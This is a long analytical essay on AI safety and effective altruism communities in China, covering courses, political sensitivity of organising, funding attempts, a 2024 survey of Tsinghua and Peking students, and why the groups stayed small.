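The compilers describe themselves as non-Chinese volunteers with a background in China studies. They expected that most users would not read Chinese easily, so they chose many English sources. The list covers how the Communist Party makes policy, how regulators drafted the rules on algorithms and deepfakes, whether China is racing the United States to build general AI, and how the two might cooperate. It leaves technical alignment to other courses.

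This work is useful, and its compilers are unusually frank about its limits. They say they spent several hours collecting and checking material, warn against claims that "China does X", and admit that they know of no systematic analysis of Chinese spending on AI safety. The work also helps to build the China expertise that 80,000 Hours asked for in 2018. But the discussion group teaches foreigners about China, the reverse of Concordia's lectures, so listing it among Chinese alignment courses would credit the mainland with a programme for foreigners.

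### Teaching in 2026

Searches found no announcement of a Chinese-language alignment cohort, summer school or student research programme for 2026, though they would have missed a cohort advertised only on WeChat. The BIMSA class of April 2025 is the latest mainland course with a confirmed date.

In mid-2026, Concordia AI used its English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, to announce that year's edition of its report on the field, an accompanying interactive website, and a forum on the safety of frontier models and AI agents. These serve people who already work on AI or write policy for it. Students can learn from the report, but it is not a course.

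In Hong Kong, people can still advertise reading groups openly. *AI Safety Hong Kong Social 1 Reading Group 1*, a notice on LessWrong, invites anyone interested to discuss a paper, blog post or chapter for two hours, followed by drinks. Newcomers need no expertise and receive the address when they register.

Concordia's monitoring suggests that a new mainland course might add material on loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The BIMSA class spent a lecture on adversarial attacks, which mainly concern misuse, but its published description did not mention loss of control.

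## How the groups handled political sensitivity

The public listing for the April 2025 language-model class in Beijing gave its room number and online login. The effective altruism fellowship at NYU Shanghai did not mention effective altruism in its advertising, and its founder adjusted names, meeting places and emails after taking advice. Both courses touched on AI, but the fellowship was more politically sensitive because of who ran it, who supported it from abroad and how it described its purpose.

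### Where the sensitivity comes from

Independent organising is risky whatever the subject. Students who recruit across several campuses without registering break the rules even if the group is a chess club. The police monitoring that Wang described in 2018, the sort of case people often have in mind, concerned missionaries. It involved organising, religion and foreign ties together, so it can't show which of these the police objected to.

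Foreign ties and money are a separate problem that doesn't depend on a group's size. A reading group of five with a grant from Oxford has this problem, even though a group of 50 with Chinese donors may not.

A movement's language can also cause trouble, as Todd feared when he objected to a Chinese name for effective altruism that sounded like a political ideology. The groups' audience may be as wary of such language as officials are. A commenter on Lao Mein's *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023) claimed that most Chinese families have recent memories of sophisticated people who professed altruism and then duped them. The commenter gave no source, but a group that introduces itself as altruistic should probably expect some suspicion.

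Finally, some topics are sensitive no matter who discusses them, and rivalry with the United States is the clearest case. In July 2026 a podcast host asked a Chinese professor about *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario in which the two countries race to build superhuman AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), the professor said people there didn't read it because it was "too political". The professor publishes on AI safety, so the objection was presumably to the scenario's geopolitics.

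Lao Mein had described the same difficulty in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. A Chinese scientist who passed on an American call for limits on AI would be doing so while the United States was trying to hold back China's AI industry. Students who debate whether China should accept such limits are discussing foreign policy, even if they care only about safety.

The rivalry makes other governments suspicious as well. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* notes that since September 2020, Britain has required security vetting for students from certain countries, including China, who want to do postgraduate work in AI. Chinese students can also lose opportunities at home, where more than six months of study abroad may disqualify them from some public-sector jobs, such as police posts.

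### Neutral names and plain advertising

A neutral name such as "Arete" mostly reduces the risk from movement language, because it doesn't suggest an ideology. It does little about the risk from foreign ties, since any committee that considers registering the group will ask who is behind it. At NYU Shanghai, an organisation in Oxford was among those behind the group.

Leaving EA terms out of the advertising has the same benefit, but hides the group from people like the Shanghai student who went looking for an EA group. It also attracts people who might have stayed away from an EA course. That can be good for discussion, but some of them will feel misled when they see the reading list.

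A comment on *AI Safety in China: Part 2* shows how plain wording can become concealment. The commenter had heard in Albania about foreign religious groups that offered free English classes, and thought the classes were mainly a way to recruit. The commenter suggested teaching coding in China as a platform for discussing AI, and added that the organisers could say so openly in their marketing.

The idea is acceptable if the group is upfront. A class called "Coding and AI fundamentals" can reasonably include AI risk, but if it existed to recruit for an unnamed movement, it would confirm people's suspicion of professed altruists. A group can keep its poster bland without losing much trust if it tells people before the first session where the readings come from.

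### Meeting off campus or under a professor

At NYU Shanghai the administration pressed the group to meet off campus, so doing so protected the university at least as much as the students. Off campus, nobody has to approve a topic or book a room, but students who recruit one another may still count as an unregistered society, and they still have the foreign tie.

Off-campus groups also miss people who would have come across them on campus. Someone must find a space and perhaps pay for it, and the arrangement may end when that person graduates. Like moving off campus, the plan for clubs in *Engaging international high school students in China into EA* shifted the activity to institutions that its proposers thought the government watched less closely.

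Having a professor host the meetings addresses the problem of independent organising much more directly, because a seminar belongs to a department and the professor is still there after the students leave. The administration at NYU Shanghai also suggested this.

A student group that works under a professor gives up some control over what it discusses. The professor may reasonably refuse a session on US-China rivalry, or on how much students should give to charity, to protect their reputation and career. The Cognitive Revolution reported in 2026 that AI safety work in China takes place in universities, among people on institutional career tracks. It contrasted this with American nonprofits, where a few people persuade one wealthy patron and pursue an unpopular idea for a decade. AI safety was an odd idea when Western groups took it up, and a group under a professor is likely to discuss fewer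 such ideas, though it is also likely to last longer.

### Introductions and private forms

Inviting people through acquaintances limits how many strangers know who belongs to a group. Somebody removed the go-between's name from *question about contacting eas in china*, which protected that person but made the advice to use connections useless to anyone who didn't already know whom to ask.

A private form partly solves the problem of newcomers needing a friend in the group to make contact. In *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, gpcn sent people who wanted to help with translations and outreach to such a form, and warned that the public comments would not be checked often. A form also lets the organisers decide whom to answer and keeps the conversation off a public page.

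Because gpcn named no organisers or programmes, a cautious student in China would have had to give personal details to people they couldn't identify. The group needs careful members, but the students most alert to political risk might be the least willing to do that.

### Technical and officially accepted subjects

Keeping to technical work avoids most sensitive topics and nearly all movement language. For example, students can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers without calling themselves effective altruists. The main drawback is that this can leave students less motivated, because those who learn only the technique may never hear why some people consider the problem urgent.

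Some outsiders wanted to go further and borrow the state's phrases. A commenter under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* proposed using 提法 (tifa), the set formulas in which Party members and officials express priorities. One example replaced "We do not know how to build an AI that knows human values" with "We do not know how to build an AI with Chinese characteristics", and another described unaligned AI as a member of the "hostile forces".

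Lao Mein told a commenter, who admitted to knowing little about Chinese language or culture, that the slogans were play-acting and that Westerners should not join in. Another reader worried that someone who saw AI described in these phrases might mistake it for a powerful new nation. The slogans would then bring back the topic of national rivalry, which a technical group is trying to avoid. Ordinary technical Chinese seems safer and clearer.

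AI Governance Exchange chose Singapore for work that can't avoid the rivalry. In Manifund's *AI Safety Bridge in China Seed Funding*, it sought money to connect people in China and the West through Singapore, which it described as a neutral hub. It gave its name and purpose openly, and asked for help incorporating so that it could receive grants and sign agreements. Working through Singapore may suit researchers who already travel to conferences, but it does little for first-year students at universities in China.

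### The anonymous proposal on Manifund

The *EA Community Building Initiative in China* is the best example of several precautions used together. Its anonymous organisers asked for $70,000 on Manifund to build a "vibrant community of effective donors" by publishing writing adapted for Chinese readers, bringing those readers together in person, and training students and professionals. The project was mainly about giving, so any benefit to AI safety would have been indirect.

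They explained on their Manifund profile that they stayed anonymous because, for the sake of "domestic optics", organisations native to China do better without an explicit connection to platforms outside the country. When a reader asked how they guarded against corruption, they said they were quite transparent on their Chinese platforms but couldn't publicise those on Manifund.

On this account, the group was hiding its identity from foreign readers, while its Chinese audience and any official who looked could apparently see its work. Anonymity hid the link between that work and a foreign fundraising page, but it did not reduce the risk of organising independently.

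The group's other choices fit this reading. It took most of its money from wealthy people in China, so it depended less on foreign donors. It also wrote its own material instead of translating the movement's, which made foreign vocabulary less of a problem. The organisers quoted Todd's description of building a local movement from scratch and said they had come to the same idea independently.

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd recommended that early efforts go into personal contact with a small number of people instead of mass media. The anonymous group worked in the opposite order, publishing articles first and then meeting its readers. Publishing first lets strangers find the ideas without knowing anyone in the group, but it also exposes the ideas to the public before a circle of trusted people has tested them, which was the danger Todd most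 wanted to avoid.

The organisers gave foreign donors very little information about themselves. They claimed to have attended several EA conferences, to have received money from several notable funders and to be on good terms with respected organisations, but named none of them. Anyone who wanted to know more, or to rule out a scam, could write to a forwarding address.

Some donors found this sufficient. One gave $75, saying the proposal was "worded carefully enough" to suggest that the team knew what it was doing. Another trusted the organisers' local expertise on contested subjects such as animal welfare. A third compared all the projects in the funding round and judged this one among the more convincing. Careful wording is weak evidence, since a fraudster can write carefully too. The private email address was a much better safeguard, but no commenter reported using it.

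The round was apparently the one described in *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, for which an unnamed member of the movement had supplied the matching money. It used quadratic funding, which favors projects with many donors. In the standard formula, a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. Four donations of $25 would give a total of $400, because (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400, while one donation of $100 would give a total of $100. In practice, a fixed pool limits the match.

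Such a formula disadvantages an anonymous group. Its own readers were the most likely source of many small donations, but asking them to give on Manifund would have created the public connection it wanted to avoid.

The project received $3,934, less than 6 per cent of its goal, and all of it went on salary. The money came in 20 payments, 11 of them $75 or less. One payment of $1,628, 41 per cent of the total, may have been the match, though Manifund's list doesn't label it. Lao Mein wrote of having lived in China on $12,000 a year, and at that rate the money would have supported one person for about four months.

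The organisers closed the request after around six months without donations. They said they were continuing, and that a "small, organically Chinese" community was starting to form. They reported more than ten events, with a typical attendance of 50. If even a few of those were in person, the group was holding larger gatherings than the 20 people police had reportedly allowed Wang's missionary friends.

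It is unclear how much money the organisers lost by staying anonymous, since many named projects also miss their funding targets. But anonymity did prevent other groups in China from learning from their methods, because the organisers withheld the structure of the project and every subproject.

### Is AI safety itself sensitive?

The founder of the NYU Shanghai fellowship strongly recommended consulting China experts before starting any altruistic project in the country. For work on AI and China, 80,000 Hours similarly recommends building a good network and not acting alone, even when acting alone seems justified.

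Suppose ten people are each considering launching a public group, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent, and the damage may affect all ten. Talking to one another first would reduce that chance, but anonymous groups find this difficult. That difficulty is probably the best argument for a shared private contact point such as gpcn's form.

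People with local experience sometimes disagree about how risky a project is. The students who proposed high-school clubs said that an organisation already operating in China had suggested the idea and offered to support it, but the NYU Shanghai founder, who had also organised in China, called the same plan particularly risky. The advice to consult people with local experience is most useful to foreigners. A student who grew up in Chengdu may judge a local official better than a China expert in Oxford, and has less need to ask permission before trying something small.

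Lao Mein, by contrast, thought in 2023 that AI safety itself was hardly sensitive. A commenter on *AI Safety in China: Part 2* asked how the government would react to a well-funded project that hired Chinese researchers to work on alignment. Lao Mein answered that the most likely response was "nothing", and that there would be less reason to worry if the government cared about the subject.

This forecast was about paid technical research and didn't cover what would happen to an unregistered student club. Lao Mein considered EA a toxic brand in China that AI safety should drop, and in the same post called Beijing hard to predict.

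The forecast depended on official indifference, which didn't last. A reader soon pointed out that some prominent Chinese figures had signed that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. 80,000 Hours reports that leading institutions set up the China AI Development and Safety Association in 2024, and that a 2025 national governance framework acknowledged the threat of losing human control of AI.

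In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for safeguards against loss of control to improve faster as AI advances, and for systems to keep AI under human control, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Tsinghua University launched an AI safety hub the same month. Concordia AI was publishing safety ratings of Chinese and foreign models on the open internet without apparent difficulty.

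The podcast's host thought that "loss of control" in such speeches meant more than the state's fear of losing control over society, which is how some people interpret the phrase. The launch at Tsinghua supports him, because researchers there presented work that drew on Western organisations which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Lao Mein was right that technical AI safety could become an ordinary subject in China, where students can now quote the president when they discuss loss of control.

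Official approval of a subject does not mean approval of anyone who wants to organise around it. The Tsinghua hub belongs to a college, and the podcast found no Chinese counterpart to America's independent AI safety nonprofits. Approval could even make independent groups more politically sensitive, since officials may care more about who speaks for a national priority than about who runs an obscure hobby. The host also recorded the episode under Chatham House rules and named none of the people or institutions he had visited, even though the researchers worked on an officially endorsed subject. He may have done this to encourage franker conversations or to protect commercial secrets.

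For a new group interested mainly in AI, the evidence favours dropping the EA label and working inside a university. Lao Mein recommended dropping the label for cultural reasons, and the official record since then adds a political reason. A group that wants to compare causes or encourage giving gains much less from the change, because the official endorsement of AI safety does not extend to effective altruism.

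### The record of official interference

There is no known published account of police or censors closing, questioning or censoring an EA, rationalist or AI safety group in mainland China. The closest documented case is the refusal at NYU Shanghai, which came from a university committee after a friendly meeting. The website of CSAGI, the small alignment group, went offline, but nobody blamed censorship, and the group complained of a lack of money.

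The lack of public accounts is weak evidence that no serious incident occurred. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that at least one had occurred, and a 20 per cent chance that someone would then have described it in public. Finding no account would lower the chance of an incident only to about 26 per cent. The precautions may also have prevented incidents, so an absence of incidents wouldn't show that they were unnecessary.

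Accounts from people who could speak freely are stronger evidence. The founder of the NYU Shanghai group had moved to New York and was writing to warn future organisers, so had good reason to mention any visit from the police. The founder mentioned none, but did describe a committee, a suggestion to merge with another club and a general need to be wary. The participants who stayed in China have published nothing about what happened to them afterwards.

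## Why the groups stayed small

There is no record of a crackdown, so the groups probably stayed small for more ordinary reasons. In two LessWrong posts in 2023, Lao Mein argued that Chinese people distrust altruism and would respond better to good salaries. Others blamed the movement's own caution, the rules on student societies, the language barrier or organisers moving away.

### Two guesses at the numbers

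In *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (May 2023), Lao Mein guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in AI safety in China, most of them expatriates and most involved in EA. Lao Mein put the number working on technical alignment at fewer than ten. A commenter on Lao Mein's April post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, said the team building the Chinese EA community was "like 10 people" of "various degrees of Chinese background" who had been working on it for a few years.

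The two figures are consistent, since ten community builders and a handful of technical researchers would total between 10 and 20. But they may not be independent, because Lao Mein could have read the comment before making the guess. Neither writer explained how they had counted. The commenter seemed to know the team but didn't say where its members lived. Lao Mein did not yet work in the field and had looked for it mainly on forums full of expatriates, which would make the field seem mostly expatriate.

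The definition of the field matters even more. In 2022, Concordia's analyst described many Chinese AI safety researchers working on robustness and interpretability. Lao Mein's figure is plausible only if it excludes most of them and counts people who came to the subject because they worried about advanced AI.

The figure also counts only jobs, so it is a poor guide to how many people were interested. In 2023, EA Hong Kong had more than 200 people on its Slack channel but only two paid organisers, both part-time. The guesses are good enough to show that very few people did this work for a living in 2023, but not how many students would have come to a meeting.

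### Distrust of altruism and the case for paying people

Lao Mein complained in April that Chinese members of the EA movement had been trying to build a field for more than five years, and added, "I see no field." The main reason Lao Mein could find was a lack of people who knew both the Western EA world and Chinese technical circles. CSAGI, for example, had trouble finding donors without such a go-between.

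The post's other explanation was that Chinese people saw altruism as naive. Lao Mein had heard Chinese people call it childishly naive for an American to go to college out of a wish to change the world. In the comments, Lao Mein said that people held volunteering in contempt because they thought only someone whose time was worthless would give it away, and that they considered donating to charity naive too.

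By May, Lao Mein no longer mentioned the shortage of go-betweens and mostly blamed altruism. Lao Mein argued that EA's name did harm because of the idea of altruism itself, not any particular cause the movement supported, and that AI safety should therefore drop its connection to EA.

Lao Mein's alternative was to pay researchers unusually well and let them tell their friends. In Lao Mein's view, Chinese engineers already found AI safety interesting but forgot about it because nobody could make a career of it. Well-paid jobs doing easily recognisable research, such as interpretability, would give the field status. Lao Mein thought that hiring ten graduates in Shanghai to do technical alignment would do more to build the field than hiring ten expatriates in Beijing to do field-building.

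Lao Mein put starting pay at around $30,000 for a competent machine learning graduate and over $100,000 for the best graduates of the best universities. Hiring ten people at the lower rate would cost about $300,000 a year, before computing and office space. That is more than four times what the anonymous community organisers sought on Manifund and about 76 times what they raised.

Besides money, demands about researchers' future work were an obstacle to hiring. Lao Mein said some in the movement wanted to hire only people who would never work on making AI more capable, and that Chinese researchers found this repugnant. This demand would rule out many of the recently laid-off researchers Lao Mein hoped to attract, because they might need to go back to an ordinary AI company later.

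Lao Mein openly wanted a job in AI safety, and so had a personal interest in proposing that researchers be paid well. The evidence for the plan came largely from coworkers who had talked of changing jobs for good pay, which is easy to say to a colleague without acting on it. These coworkers also already worked for a salary, and a second-year student with free evenings may care less about pay.

### Claims about a "Chinese mindset"

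One reader complained that the April post offered almost no evidence and asked for links to sources such as Chinese newspapers. Lao Mein later promised a detailed post, with many citations, on why altruism was a bad match for China. The claims in the two 2023 posts rest on one person's experience, so "the Chinese mindset" is best read as the mindset of people Lao Mein knew.

By contrast, another commenter, who had not lived in China since 2015, described many young Chinese friends and online contacts who valued equality, freedom and altruism and were trying to do some good. This commenter had also given the magazine interview on AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views, after which a few readers got in touch to say they were interested in EA or AI safety.

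The same commenter thought it unfair to accuse organisers of just hoping for a field, because EA had been much less mainstream five years earlier, even in the United States. But they agreed with Lao Mein that the lack of go-betweens was a major bottleneck. The person who had counted about ten community builders blamed a severe shortage of money and, above all, of capable people.

Someone else pointed out that the Party itself praises altruism. Schoolchildren learn about Lei Feng, a soldier held up as a model of selfless service. Lao Mein replied that altruism was still embarrassing, and later added that parents and teachers regularly take children aside to remind them that such displays are play-acting. If that is right, decades of official praise could have made altruism harder to promote, and the praise of Lei Feng is little evidence either way.

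Even people who said they were Chinese disagreed about what would put other Chinese people off EA, though each may have been right about their own friends. One said that Chinese readers would reject the "strange part" of EA, such as uploading minds to computers, extending life and minimising suffering, but would accept a plain argument for human survival. Lao Mein answered that it was much easier to win support for mind uploading and life extension than for ending factory farming.

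As supporting evidence, a commenter cited an article about 18 people who walked past an injured two-year-old. In a survey the article quoted, 71 per cent of respondents thought the passers-by had been afraid of getting into trouble. That result is evidence that people fear being blamed for an accident, and people can have that fear and still care about the child.

In *Looking for co-organizers to start an EA awareness group*, the Shanghai student who wanted a national group complained that corruption was making Chinese charities less effective. People who distrust charities because they think the money is wasted are a natural audience for a movement that checks how charities spend it. A commenter on *AI Safety in China: Part 2* thought most people had nothing against altruists who claimed no status or moral authority. If that is right, organisers have a reason to change how they introduce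 themselves. Only the belief that strangers have no claim on one's help directly contradicts EA, and nobody in either discussion had data on how many Chinese students hold it.

### What each explanation would predict

The explanations are easier to compare if each is treated as the main cause and checked against what happened.

| Explanation | What we should see if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
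| Cultural rejection | Groups fail wherever Chinese culture is strong, and events adapted for Chinese audiences draw almost nobody |
| Deliberate restraint | Capable organisers hold back, and those who ignore the advice grow |
| Approval rules | Independent clubs struggle while universities expand work on the same subject |
| Lack of paid jobs | People show interest, then go and work on something else |
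| Language | English-speaking campuses and places with good translations do much better |
| Organiser turnover | Groups run well and stop when someone leaves |
| The collapse of FTX | Groups are healthy until November 2022 and shrink afterwards |

The collapse of FTX is the weakest of these explanations. Almost all of the five years that Lao Mein describes as lacking a field came before the exchange collapsed. The NYU Shanghai fellowship began two months before the collapse, continued through it, and still had about 12 participants in its final semester.

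No survey has turned up on what Chinese students thought of FTX. Even in the United States, its collapse seems to have mattered little to people outside effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that only 13 of 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or its founder when asked about the movement. The damage was greater inside the movement, where over 30 per cent of members surveyed said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. FTX's foundation also stopped giving money, and some other donors became more cautious about funding community building. The collapse may have made it harder to fund a mainland group in 2023, but it can't explain why the groups were small in earlier years.

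Language is a slightly better explanation, but the barrier probably affected who could join more than whether a group could exist. It kept out students who read only Chinese, while the most likely early recruits could manage in English. NYU Shanghai taught in English, and its group still remained tiny. A commenter on Lao Mein's May post gave language more weight, arguing that it explained almost all of the lack of AI safety activity in China and that Chinese audiences would be about as receptive as Western ones to a competent presentation.

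Turnover could explain what happened at NYU Shanghai, where the founder said the group would have continued if its organisers had stayed. But turnover threatens a group partly because the group is small. Suppose each organiser has a 30 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. A group with one organiser has a 30 per cent chance of losing its entire leadership, while a group with three has a chance of under 3 per cent, if they decide independently. Turnover can therefore stop a small group from growing, but it doesn't explain why only one or two people were running it.

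Deliberate restraint certainly had some effect, because organisers said it did. Todd advised against publicity in 2018, and gpcn still thought it wise to avoid broad outreach some years later. One donor to the anonymous project on Manifund believed that community building in China had been "stymied by a single speculative, outdated and honestly mildly insulting post". But the post could only deter people who had read it or taken advice from someone who had. Chinese students who had never heard of Todd were free to start groups, but apparently they either didn't or did so privately.

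The anonymous group also fits that donor's theory poorly, because it published first, against Todd's advice, and still stayed small. The group named a lack of money as the most likely cause of failure.

### Small groups across the region

Groups elsewhere in Asia help separate the effect of Chinese politics from other reasons the groups stayed small. Most of them did not face mainland rules, but they were small too. According to *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem*, Japan's group had about seven active core members in late 2023. Vietnam's had restarted many times and lacked people with enough time and commitment. Singapore's had recently switched from full-time staff to volunteers, and Thailand had no official group.

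Japan is a useful test of the language explanation. By late 2023 its organisers had put the complete EA handbook online in Japanese and had run an introductory fellowship and an AI study group in Japanese. They had two grant-funded part-time organisers and a separately funded translation team. People wanted roughly the same things for Chinese. With these resources, the Japanese group had gained seven core members and held a student conference with about 30 attendees. The website was new, so the translations might have brought in more people later, but they did not attract large numbers straight away.

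Indonesia's EA group is evidence against the idea that attitudes to charity determine how large a group becomes. Its organisers describe the country as regularly near the top of the World Giving Index, which ranks countries by generosity. Yet a year after it started, the group had about 40 members, only two of them students, and no university chapter. It is therefore hard to infer much about Chinese culture from the small size of China's groups.

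Taiwan and Hong Kong offer more direct evidence on the cultural claim. Taiwan had reading groups until their organisers went abroad, and Hong Kong has had a long-lived group. These groups should not have formed if an ancient, family-centred Chinese tradition made EA repulsive. They are weaker evidence about attitudes that developed under Communist rule, such as suspicion of official campaigns for selflessness, because people in Taiwan and Hong Kong did not grow up with those campaigns.

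The anonymous mainland group's experience does provide evidence about attitudes on the mainland. If its account of its audiences and its wealthy Chinese donors is even roughly right, some mainland residents will spend an evening learning about effective giving and others will fund it. But the organisers adapted their writing for Chinese readers, so people could still dislike the imported version. The group's success would contradict only the stronger claim that any appeal to altruism must fail.

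The satisfied participants at NYU Shanghai are weaker evidence, because the founder did not say how many of them were Chinese. The founder also considered culture relevant. In the retrospective, Arghya cited nationalist policies and cultural norms as reasons the movement might struggle in China, but also hoped that younger donors who made their money in technology would support global health.

Popular opinion may matter less than this argument assumed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 and estimated that only 1 to 2 per cent really knew what effective altruism was. When researchers gave a short description to people who didn't know, 57 per cent responded positively. A movement can run hundreds of meetings in a country where nearly everyone ignores it, and in China too it needs only a small, unusual minority.

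### What students at Tsinghua and Peking thought

The best data on Chinese students comes from a survey on 18 to 20 April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports 1,028 valid responses, collected through Treehole, an online forum that each university restricts to its current students. It lists 510 responses from Tsinghua and 518 from Peking University, although the percentages in its notes on method imply the reverse. Respondents received between 3 and 20 yuan (less than $3) through WeChat.

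| Question | Chinese students | US adults, in polls the report cites |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Do you worry about AI's effects on your daily life? | 31% worried, 49% little or not at all | 72% little or not at all |
| Should developers pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | 51–61% yes |
| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | 55–82% yes |
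| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% yes, 33% no | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |

Twenty-six per cent of the students agreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 61 per cent disagreed.

These students were more hopeful about AI than Americans were. A later KPMG survey of 47 countries, which The New York Times cites in *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?*, found a similar difference. In China, 69 per cent of people said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent in the United States.

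The students' answers about danger were mixed. Asked to rank possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans gave AI a similarly low rank in an earlier poll. Asked which risks from AI concerned them most, the Chinese students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy first, but existential risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes. A larger share of the students than of Americans worried about AI in daily life.

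Hearing more about AI and its risks would not necessarily have changed students' minds. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, yet fewer of them expected it to surpass human intelligence. However, knowing more about AI doesn't mean they had heard the specific arguments about losing control of it.

The survey's respondents volunteered on a forum and may care more about AI than their classmates do. They were students at two elite universities in Beijing, so they can't represent the country. They had to provide WeChat IDs to receive payment, which could have discouraged frank answers. Corvino and Li thought this was most likely to affect answers about regulation and cooperation with the United States. But many students named surveillance as their main concern, so at least some were willing to give a politically awkward answer.

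The results on extinction are also only loosely comparable. The report describes the Chinese results as agreement that AI could pose a threat, and the American results as how likely people thought extinction was. The American polls were also about a year older, from a time when an open letter calling for a pause was fresh in people's minds. There is probably a real gap, but the difference between 17 and 44 per cent is not a reliable measure of its size.

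Boshen Li, one of the survey's authors, has interned at Concordia AI, according to his Jamestown Foundation page. The connection gives little reason to doubt the survey's findings, because Concordia wants more attention for AI safety and might have preferred more alarming results.

### Lack of concern or lack of somewhere to go?

The survey is fair evidence that these students were, on average, not very worried about human extinction, but weak evidence that too few of them cared to form a club. Seventeen per cent of the 1,028 students surveyed is about 178 people. If one in ten of them had given up an evening a week, this sample alone would have produced 18 members, just short of the 20 founders that a registered society needs. The two universities have many times more students than the survey sampled.

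The survey had no questions about whether respondents had heard of a course or reading group, would join one, or had considered a career in AI safety, so we can't know from it how many of the 178 had looked for a way to get involved. They may have been mildly concerned but busy with other things, as most people are when it comes to most large risks. This seems to be true of Lao Mein's coworkers.

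A low average could still hurt a group indirectly. A student whose friends all think AI will turn out well has fewer people to invite and may feel foolish inviting them. A professor may see little demand for a seminar. These effects make organising harder, but the survey suggests that a capable organiser with permission to advertise could still have filled a room at either university in 2024.

### The laboratories grew anyway

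In April 2023, Lao Mein predicted that, on current trends, China would still have no AI safety field in five years. Sixteen months later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared concerns about extreme risks from AI. This had been unclear for most of the previous five years. The evidence included a growing number of research papers, public statements and government documents. The concerns had first gained momentum among the country's elite technical researchers.

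This growth is strong evidence against indifference to AI safety. It also fits Lao Mein's remark that AI safety was an easy idea to discuss in China, and the accuracy of that remark is part of why the prediction of stagnation failed. Researchers took up the subject when it became a normal part of technical work.

A laboratory recruits students with a thesis topic, a supervisor and a way to earn a living. We can't conclude from its growth that altruism was the obstacle for the groups, because we don't know how the same students would have responded to an invitation to do the most good they could. Some may have joined a laboratory to prevent a catastrophe and others because language models were a good field to be in, and we can't tell which from their papers.

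The growth also does not show that pay was decisive, because ChatGPT had brought the subject to wide attention, officials had begun to discuss it, and public research money was available. There is no record of anyone trying Lao Mein's plan for well-paid alignment jobs outside the universities.

If the approval rules for registering a group are the main obstacle, AI safety should grow inside universities while independent clubs stay small. The same should happen if the main obstacle is a lack of paid work, because the positions are at universities. Both obstacles were present at the same time, so a student who chose a laboratory over a reading group had both reasons to do so.

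### Why there were so few groups, and why each was small

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how few visible groups mainland China had with how small those groups were. Mainland rules are a good explanation for the small number of visible groups but a poor one for their size, since groups in freer places were also small.

Hong Kong's socials drew 8 to 20 people, which gives a rough idea of how many people the rules might have kept from meeting on the mainland. If ten mainland cities had each had a group that size, 80 to 200 people would have been meeting regularly. That would have made a large difference to anyone looking for a job candidate or a co-organiser, but the movement would still have been very small for a country of 1.4 billion people.

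The most likely explanation is that approval rules and deliberate restraint kept the number of groups down, while a lack of paid work and the loss of organisers kept each group from growing. Language limited who could join. FTX probably had little effect except on funding. Some distrust of altruism is plausible, since several people who knew China reported it independently, but nobody has shown that it is common enough among students to matter more than the other causes.

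The effects of organisers' restraint and the approval rules are especially hard to separate, because organisers held back partly out of fear of how the authorities would react. Private groups also leave no public record, so the number of groups may be wrong.

The role of altruism would be easier to test. A department could invite all its students to the same eight-week course on AI risk, describing it to a random half as technical training and to the other half as a way to help prevent a catastrophe. With 1,000 students in each half, a difference between sign-up rates of 2 and 4 per cent would be large enough to detect. Attendance in the final week would show whether students who came for the skills had become interested enough in the problem to stay.

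## Where organisers and participants went

A small group can still matter if a few of its members go on to work on AI safety. Nobody appears to have published a list of what organisers and participants in any mainland EA, rationalist or AI safety group did next. The public record consists of one organiser's account of leaving, a few professional biographies from one Beijing employer, and a lot of advice about possible career paths.

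### From Shanghai to New York

The founder of the NYU Shanghai fellowship has published the only full account of one person's path. The founder went to China out of admiration for East Asian culture and, after moving to New York, took about a year off from active organising. At the time of the 2024 retrospective, the founder was taking part in EA discussions on the American East Coast and planned to organise again at NYU in the coming academic year, aiming for better coordination among students in New York and with the movement elsewhere. The retrospective was written before that year began, so it doesn't show whether the plan worked out.

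The founder did not expect to do much in-person organising in China any time soon, but offered to advise anyone who wanted to. People hoping to start fellowships there had already been in touch. An organiser who leaves can still give later organisers some help, but can't handle local tasks such as booking rooms or talking to the committee.

This path is a poor guide to what a Chinese student would do. NYU's degrees include time at its other campuses, so the founder could move to New York without starting again. A Fudan student making the same move would need a place at a new university, a visa and probably a lot of money. The founder also kept organising while doing academic research, and doesn't describe a job in AI safety.

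The participants are harder to trace. The founder counted conference visits and pledges, but did not say where any of the 12 people in the final semester later studied or worked.

### Research fellowships and who counts as Chinese

A student interested in AI safety would usually go on to a research fellowship such as MATS in the United States, or ERA or Pivotal in Britain. The Singapore AI Safety Hub is a closer option. The alumni lists of all four have not been searched for former members of mainland groups, so it is not known how many there are, if any. MATS reports how many of its past participants now work in the field, but that figure covers all nationalities and can't be applied to the Chinese participants alone.

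Anyone who goes through those lists will have to decide whom to count. Counting by university could miss a Chinese citizen whose alumni page entry says only "Cambridge", and it would include the NYU Shanghai founder, who went to China as an admirer from outside. Counting by surname would be worse, since it would include Singaporeans and Americans of Chinese descent who have never lived on the mainland.

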